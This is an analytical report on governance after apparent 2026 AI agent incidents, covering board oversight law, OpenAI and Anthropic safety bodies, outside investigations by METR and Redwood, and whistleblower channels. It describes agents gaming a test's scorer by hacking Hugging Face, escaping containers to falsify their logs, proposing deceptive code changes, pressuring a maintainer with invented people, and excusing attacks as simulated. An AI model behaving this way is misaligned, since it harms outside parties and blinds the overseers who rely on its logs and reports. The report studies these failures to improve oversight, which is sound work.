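In 2024, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers, argued that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. People would dispute what the evidence meant, and stopping would be expensive. Shlegeris later added, in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, that continuing might even be justified if using the model was the best way to reduce the danger from other AI systems.

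The evidence in July 2026 was unusually hard to dispute because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and the agents had described what they were doing in their written reasoning. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and so did one of the outside investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The June incident is a better test of whether people would dispute the evidence, because there was no outside victim to settle the matter. As far as anyone has reported, the responders who let the hacking test continue did not argue about what the evidence meant. They accepted an innocent-sounding explanation, which is perhaps more worrying than the dispute Shlegeris expected.

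The July incident also differs from an AI trying to escape for its own purposes. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Signs that a model was seeking lasting freedom from its developer would be more alarming but easier to dispute, because much would depend on how people interpreted the model's motives.

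The persistent model was a prototype that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to sell, so the company lost research time but no sales by withdrawing it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, yet customers could still buy GPT-5.6 in late August. OpenAI has a decent defence for keeping it on sale, since the July agents ran with reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Still, withdrawing the prototype while keeping the product on sale is largely what one would expect from Shlegeris's argument.

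The delays to models that OpenAI did mean to sell are better evidence against the argument. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported one such delay, though the stated reason was Astra's capabilities rather than anything it had done. The two-week training pause also affected future products. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI therefore accepted a competitive disadvantage that its main rival thought unnecessary.

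The September pause followed less serious events. The SEC said that the agents had not accessed any non-public information on its site, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe event the company had seen. So OpenAI was willing to stop training even though the evidence was weaker than in July. But the Los Angeles Times reported that lawmakers were by then pressing AI companies to slow down. That pressure may have influenced the decision as much as the evidence did.

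A full test would require a company to halt a product line by withdrawing a model from paying customers and stopping work on its successors. OpenAI did not do this in July. The long-running model comes closer to such a test than the prototype in one respect, because it was useful enough for OpenAI to want it back. OpenAI stopped using the model, changed it and then resumed using it, so future disputes may be less about whether to stop than about what must happen before a restart.

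Redwood Research proposes a much stricter minimum than OpenAI applied. It says that a company that catches a production model seriously trying to escape or to sabotage research should disclose this and halt almost all use of every model that is about as capable or more so. The models should return only when an independent group with no conflict of interest agrees that this is the best way to reduce risk. OpenAI decided for itself that the long-running model could return, and described the model's failures publicly only after restoring access. Applying Redwood's standard to the July prototype would arguably have required OpenAI to take GPT-5.6 Sol off the market as well. Shlegeris doubts that companies would be this responsible in practice.

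## What the board must know and do

According to the public record, OpenAI's staff and executives decided when to stop its models and when to bring them back. The directors can overrule those decisions, but they meet only occasionally and depend on the company for most of what they know. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, addresses this problem through the duty of oversight, which requires directors and officers to set up a way for reports of serious risks to reach them and to respond to the warnings they get.

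### Two ways to breach the duty

Lawyers usually call this the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million when prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to prevent the alleged misconduct. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement because the case against the directors was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to give the company an adequate reporting system, and that a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make them liable.

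Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in 2006 and said that directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings.

Either way, the stockholders have to show bad faith. The courts' test, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2019), is that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs". A board that honestly builds a poor system, or honestly misreads a warning, has not breached the duty. Company charters usually protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware does not allow this protection for bad faith.

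Judges dismiss most of these claims, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Listeria in its products had killed three people in 2015. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Inspections had found increasingly serious problems before the outbreak, but there was no record that the board had ever discussed them.

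Blue Bell's managers reported to the board about operations in general but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety, as JD Supra explains. The court held that this was not enough for a risk so important to the business, and that the board had to at least "try" to set up its own system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations. Strine replied that this did not show that the directors were monitoring safety themselves.

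Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), about the two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner that killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn repeated an older description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff, but let the case against the directors continue. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the stockholders had made a good enough case on both kinds of breach. They alleged that the board had no means of overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and that the directors then ignored a plain warning until the second crash, in March 2019.

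Both rulings came before trial, so the judges assumed the stockholders' allegations were true. The Boeing case then settled for $237.5 million, and no court decided whether the company's directors had acted in bad faith.

In 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run a company from day to day. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* concerned claims that the company's head of human resources had ignored widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. Weeks later, he dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings in good faith, which was enough whether or not they had responded well.

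### Why the central safety risk matters most

Courts rarely have direct evidence that a director acted in bad faith, so they infer it from what the board did or failed to do. A board that never discussed most of the hundreds of risks its company faces may simply have been busy. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when an ice cream maker's board never discusses contamination or an aircraft maker's board has no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the Boeing case in a series of suits that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety and concerned the company's core risks.

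For a company that builds AI agents, the obvious candidate for board oversight is the risk that the agents do serious harm nobody ordered. OpenAI would struggle to argue otherwise, since its founding documents commit it to developing AI safely.

A court might still treat a break-in by AI agents as a cybersecurity problem, which would help the directors. In 2022 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. The stockholders complained that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity risks for more than two years. Glasscock accepted that the reporting was poor but saw no bad faith, because the board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees. He also doubted that the duty covered an ordinary business risk where the company itself had broken no law.

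I think the July incident is closer to Boeing than to SolarWinds, because OpenAI's own product did the damage. But nobody died, and judges may be less willing to infer bad faith from stolen credentials than from a plane crash.

### The safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit OpenAI Group, and each has a board. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in both, while the Safety Advisory Group works inside the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside Anthropic, chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

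| | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | Safety leaders from across OpenAI | Part-time directors of the foundation | Trustees who may not directly own Anthropic stock |
| What it receives | Evidence about models' abilities and safeguards | Briefings from the company | Notice of some major corporate changes |
| What it can stop | Nothing by itself, since it only makes recommendations | The release of a model | Nothing directly, but it can replace directors |
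| Known part in the July 2026 incidents | Reviewed OpenAI's investigation and repairs | Oversaw the review and received regular briefings | None made public |

The committee began with much less authority. According to OpenAI (2024), when the board created it in May 2024, its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations. Altman left the committee that September. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the power to delay a model's launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

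The committee's current powers come from a deal over OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring, and in return OpenAI made commitments, including those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee can order safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It also has what the agreement calls an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

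The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quotes his testimony. His account is encouraging, though OpenAI has not explained which models were delayed or what worried the committee.

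A power to halt releases would have been little use in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the persistent model and so might never have brought it to the committee for a launch review. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and "safety measures" could presumably include stopping an internal test, but somebody would first have had to tell the committee that the test was a problem.

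The agreement is weaker on this point than it looks. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives all the information regularly shared with that board, along with any other safety information the board receives. But if managers do not tell the directors about an incident, this clause does not entitle Kolter to hear about it either. Strine objected to much the same arrangement at Blue Bell, where managers chose what the board would hear. The committee can ask questions, but in June it could not have asked about the message board without already knowing that it existed.

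OpenAI's reforms have not clearly fixed this, because the escalation rules the company outlined in August do not specify how serious an incident must be before the committee hears of it.

The Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Its members work for the company, so they can learn about a problem sooner than a part-time director but may find it harder to oppose an executive. When OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they addressed their letter of protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to both bodies.

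Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over a particular model. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (2026), on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, reports that the trust elects a majority of the board. A single share held through a company belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. A hacking exercise mistakenly connected to the internet would not obviously count as such an action.

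The trust could remove directors who neglect safety, which gives the board a reason to be careful. But the trustees would first have to learn of the neglect, and removing directors is a slow way to deal with an agent that is already inside someone else's network.

### Applying the test to a board in OpenAI's position

No court has found that OpenAI's directors breached the oversight duty, but the public facts can show how the test would apply to a board in their position.

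Anyone claiming that the directors ignored warnings would have to show that the warnings reached them, which looks difficult for the weeks before the break-in. If the leaders who handled the compromised server in early July did not understand the message board, they can hardly have explained it to the directors. Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of the earlier failures.

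The claim would then depend on whether the directors had tried to set up a system that could bring them such news. They had a safety and security committee, which had delayed models. Neither Blue Bell nor Boeing had a comparable committee. It would therefore be hard to show that the directors had made no attempt at oversight, and the SolarWinds case suggests that gaps in the committee's information would not be enough to prove bad faith.

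The stockholders' best reply would be that the committee focused on releases while the danger lay in internal training and testing. OpenAI had published work on monitoring its internal coding agents in March 2026, so the directors could not easily say that nobody had thought of the risk. If managers were entirely free to choose which internal incidents to report, a court might find that the board had no real system for overseeing its most important risk.

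In a stockholder lawsuit against OpenAI's directors, much would depend on the minutes. Stockholders can demand certain company records before they sue, and for this reason CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their safety work. In Boeing, the law firm Weil (2021) explains, the judge was willing to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if the records contained none. Minutes showing that, before July, OpenAI's committee had regularly asked about agents escaping their limits would be a strong defence. If the minutes covered only launches, the directors would be in more trouble.

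After 20 July, the directors could no longer say they had not been warned. A claim about this later period would be about their response, which compares well with that of Boeing's board. Boeing's directors held an optional call about the first crash more than three weeks after it happened, and later put off their own investigation. OpenAI's committee was receiving briefings on the new controls by 21 July and oversaw the review.

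What the committee decided is less clear. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company first put new safety and security requirements in place, but does not mention the committee. The committee's approval right may well have covered the restart, but outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right.

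The same test would apply to officers after the McDonald's ruling. An executive in charge of security would have a good defence if accused of ignoring a message board that nobody had explained to them. That defence would be weaker if they had never set up a way for research teams to report such a thing. The on-call staff who let the June test continue were probably not officers, so the duty would not apply to them.

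Someone also has to bring the case, and at the for-profit company the stockholders could sue over the board's conduct. The board's duty doesn't depend on the shares being publicly traded, since Blue Bell was a private company too. The foundation has no stockholders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". That one official would have to decide on their behalf whether a suit was worth bringing.

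### Whether directors need technical staff

Not For Private Gain casts doubt on whether the committee can currently do its job. Its members are part-time, and the foundation has announced no staff to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the for-profit company was the part that "ensures safety". That is a strange description of the foundation, since its committee is supposed to check the company's work.

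The evidence is also harder to interpret than it was in the older cases. A Blue Bell director could have understood a positive listeria test without training in microbiology. No test shows as plainly what it means when agents leave each other notes on a package server, and OpenAI's own specialists misjudged what those notes meant. Directors who know little about AI may not realise that an incident is serious, or may accept a reassuring explanation because they do not know what to ask next.

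The opposing view is that directors do not have to be experts. Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on officers and outside advisers, and most boards oversee engineering, medicine or finance on this basis. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that OpenAI's committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the restructuring. The two formal delays suggest that part-time directors can play such a role, at least when a launch decision comes to them.

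Boards have tended to add expertise after a disaster. Boeing agreed in its settlement to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. OpenAI's foundation similarly appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. The foundation said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

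Christiano, who will attend OpenAI's board meetings as an observer without a vote, seems unlikely to be easily reassured. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The foundation says that this work will exclude all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

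The committee would probably benefit more from a few analysts of its own who can read the company's incident reports than from a second expert. Those analysts might have connected the May sighting with the June alert. A second expert should help the committee ask better questions, but expertise would not have helped much in May or June if nobody had passed on what the staff had seen.

The foundation has the right to ask for such people. Under the agreement with California, the company must supply the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final word if the two disagree. But the two boards have almost the same members, so directors who wanted more staff for the committee would largely be asking themselves. When Not For Private Gain published its report, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board.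 The report counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

### The White House Accord

Boards may get some outside help from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

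OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams, so the auditor requirement is the larger change for them. Awkwardly, they must choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards.

The auditors' usefulness to a board will depend on whom they report to. At companies listed on US stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors hires the financial auditor and hears from it directly, so that managers cannot withhold bad news. An auditor of AI systems under the same arrangement could tell directors about incidents that managers had missed or chosen not to mention. If the auditor reports only to executives, directors will still depend on those executives to pass on the findings.

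## Who investigates, and on what terms

Auditors check a company's controls on a schedule, but after an incident someone has to work out what the AI system did and why. The company can assign its own staff, hire experts through its lawyers, or let in outside investigators who may publish what they find. OpenAI did all three after the July break-in.

### The company's own staff

A company's own employees can start investigating at once, know the systems, and can usually run the model that misbehaved. However, they may be too lenient with their employer. Anthropic was too lenient with its models in its first account of its hacking incidents, though its own employees corrected the account.

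In September, after a longer study, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation that the models had mistaken real targets for practice ones. Its staff had come to think the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it was real. They also found the models reckless, meaning willing to risk harm in order to finish a task. They conceded that they should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

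Some of the new evidence came from an experiment that few outsiders could have run. In one of the incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic's staff restarted the model from points partway through the run and edited what it saw. When they strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, the model stated that real harm was more likely but continued. It stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

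Preparing for an outside investigation evidently improved Anthropic's internal one. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently, staff discovered that their original search had also missed some records. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

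### Experts hired through lawyers

Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike, because of legal privilege. Under this rule, a court generally cannot force a client to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. In the United States, privilege can extend to experts who help the lawyer give that advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

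The underlying facts have no such protection. Someone suing OpenAI could demand the agents' logs, or ask an engineer under oath what the June alert looked like. But an expert's memo explaining which safeguard failed, and who should have noticed, might stay private permanently.

Keeping an investigation under legal privilege is reasonable in some ways, because staff may speak more freely to an expert working for a lawyer, and a company that expected every draft to be used in court might ask its experts to write nothing down. But other companies then learn nothing from the failure. Privilege also discourages partial openness, because a company that shows a privileged report to an outsider such as METR may lose the right to withhold it from people suing the company.

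Sending a report through a lawyer does not always keep it private. After a hacker stole data on more than 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the security firm Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. A company can also choose to publish its law firm's report, as the self-driving car company Cruise did.

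### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI says outside assessors help protect a company against "self-confirmation". On 29 July, it agreed to let three people investigate how the agents had behaved in the July incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR.

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice in August, for a total of six days on site. METR took no fee but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Because the credits went on the investigation itself, they were less of a threat to METR's independence than they might appear.

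The agreement listed seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's security, its own investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

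For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps this left, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Altogether the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

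They also tested whether this was enough by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI held back the worst cases from those dates.

The fuller records allowed the investigators to correct at least one basic mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

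### What the inquiry added

OpenAI's first public account described agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR found a much larger joint effort. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

The motive was different too, since most of the attacking agents were trying to fool the test's scorer rather than steal answers. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that the publication had repeated the earlier explanation until METR's report came out. The correction matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

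Some agents had falsified their own logs by breaking out of their containers (the sealed environments in which they ran) and replacing part of the system that carried out their commands. The log could then show one command while the agent ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. The cases it found were small and obvious. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

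The crudeness of these tests offers little reassurance, because a better forgery would have been harder to find. Investigators depend on logs, and METR could not rule out subtler tampering. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records, but OpenAI did not copy those records until 20 July, after agents had gained control of the cluster that held them.

The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that went unnoticed for some time, and its analysis often favoured the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was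 deceptive. When METR had a second copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

METR noticed no outright lies from Sol but was not confident that it would have caught them. A model from another developer would have been safer, though sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor's model would have created other problems.

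### Whether such terms allow independence

Critics argue that the arrangement is not independent. OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, could cut text, and can decide whether to invite anyone next time. It also gets public credit for letting outsiders in. An airline has no such control over the government investigators who look into a crash.

The strongest criticism concerns scope. The agents took over OpenAI's research cluster within a week after the period METR examined. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence does not rule out that the agents set up a lasting hidden presence inside OpenAI or copied their own weights out of the company. Patel doubts that they did, but the outsiders with the best chance of checking had agreed not to look at that week.

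OpenAI's control over the text seems to have done less damage. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the persistent model. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The published report is unflattering to OpenAI, and Cotra later wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

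METR had anticipated part of the objection in a footnote to the report. It said that it relies on good relations with companies and worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. This concern affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The worry is reasonable, because no law required OpenAI to let METR in, and a company that regretted doing so could refuse next time.

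But METR's explanation also supports much of the critics' case. An investigator who wants to be invited back will probably soften a few sentences, even if the findings are honest. Fixing this would require companies to accept the terms of an investigation before anything goes wrong, through a law or a standing contract, so that they could not punish an unwelcome report by keeping the next investigator out.

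### Two reports on Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. It had set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

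In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI was running the test, so it had to examine its own conduct as well as the model's. It admitted that it had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters against misuse, and had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. Anthropic also focused on testing in its first response, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident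 showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

Both organisations then studied Mythos 5 separately and published their findings on 23 October. AISI had some reason to blame the model and Anthropic had some reason to blame the test, so a conclusion they share is more credible than it would be from either one alone.

They agree that the model reasoned badly in a way that served its task. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that the attack was harmful, then attacked anyway, and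 often justified this by concluding that its targets were simulated. AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

The reports differ on how unusual Mythos 5 is. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, which makes it look like an outlier. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's technical paper, used 100 varied scenarios to test whether models would attack parties unrelated to their task. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also carried out such attacks.

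Both results can be right, since a model might behave well at one point in one transcript and badly elsewhere. AISI's wider test is better evidence on whether the problem extends beyond Mythos 5, but its scenarios were simulated, and models may act differently when they suspect a simulation.

Anthropic stressed that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once. AISI was more worried that false reasoning makes a model harder to monitor, because it gives a harmful action an innocent explanation. Anthropic did acknowledge that the model's reasoning would probably have got past one of its AI monitors.

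AISI said in August that it also planned to have METR review the incident. This seems wise, because AISI and Anthropic both had a stake in how much the test's design was found to have contributed to it.

### What a root-cause inquiry would need

Shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, METR set out what a full investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, it should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how their reasoning changed as events unfolded. It should also examine whether the models deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finally, it should look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause.

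METR expects such work to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner. Its inquiry at OpenAI was one of these narrower inquiries.

| What METR says investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the persistent model, which supplied about 95% of the attacking agents |
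| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, as the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The most informative test on METR's list is probably an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. It is also likely to be among the hardest to obtain, because the company would have to retrain a model and show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets.

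Even investigators with full access may not find the cause. Anthropic's staff searched their own models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, although they found that more alignment training reduced it.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is more generous than the one with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets METR read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. That permission has looked more valuable since October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR. Anthropic announced the agreement in September, and METR does not appear to have published any findings from it by early December.

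All these investigators arrived after the damage. An embedded assessor, meaning an outsider who works continuously inside a company, might have heard about OpenAI's message board in May and asked who else knew. US regulators already station examiners inside the largest banks, though a standing worry is that the examiners come to see things as the bankers do. No embedded assessors are publicly known to have started work at any AI company. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could perhaps take on the role.

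## How engineers raise concerns and what protects them

AI companies have no outside assessors working permanently inside them, so their own engineers are the most likely to notice an agent misbehaving. At OpenAI, a team saw agents using the message board in May 2026, long before anyone outside the company could have known about it. Engineers also know what their systems normally do, so they can often tell whether odd behaviour matters, though they sometimes misjudge it, as they did with the June alert.

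Engineers have several reasons to keep what they know inside the company. Confidentiality agreements cover most of it. Some engineers joined because they believe in the company's mission, and they do not want to damage it or their colleagues. Engineers also receive much of their pay in shares, which staff at a private company can often sell only when the company arranges a sale.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI. In 2024 he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

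### From a manager to the press

A worried engineer usually goes first to a manager, who can sometimes stop a test the same day. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends ordinary discussion for worries about AI safety, because judging them takes a lot of context. But a manager who wants the work finished, or who does not see why the concern is serious, may not pass it on.

The safety team is more likely than the engineer's manager to understand the behaviour, but it may have no power to stop it. At OpenAI, even the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Bypassing a manager can also damage a relationship that affects the engineer's pay and promotion.

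An anonymous channel lowers that risk. OpenAI's compliance team manages one called the Integrity Line, and the company says it can use the line to question people without learning who they are. But the content of a report can still reveal who wrote it. If only a few people saw the message board in May, OpenAI could have concluded that one of them wrote any report about it.

OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the report raises an "AI Safety Concern", the compliance team checks with experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it. Worries about an agent's unauthorised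 action would often be treated as safety concerns, since an agent can act without authorisation even when no person has broken a rule.

The board can overrule managers, but an engineer may not be able to reach it. At OpenAI, the compliance team and its experts decide whether a safety concern should go to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a review by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, found no way for someone who disagrees with the outcome to go directly to the committee.

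Engineers can report a concern to a regulator, which does not depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI tells staff they may do this without informing the company first. For some financial wrongdoing, legal protection also depends on contacting the regulator. AIWI explains that the US Supreme Court ruled in Digital Realty that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report inside their company but not to the SEC. However, a regulator may be unable to do much about a danger that breaks no law.

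Going to the press can put pressure on a company quickly, as Kokotajlo's case shows, but it is also the riskiest way to raise a concern. OpenAI lists leaks to the media among its examples of misconduct, and an engineer who talks to a reporter has little legal protection in the United States.

### The Uber email

A warning that reaches the right people may still not change anything in time. Gizmodo reported that on 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving car programme, sent an email about safety to the programme's head, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller's warning that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February".

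Miller also criticised the backup drivers, who sat in the cars to take over if the software failed. Some seemed to lack proper training or vetting. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car.

Five days later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one backup driver, who may have been watching a television show. A second person in the car might well have prevented the death, so the warning at Uber was much more specific than the one OpenAI's staff had in May.

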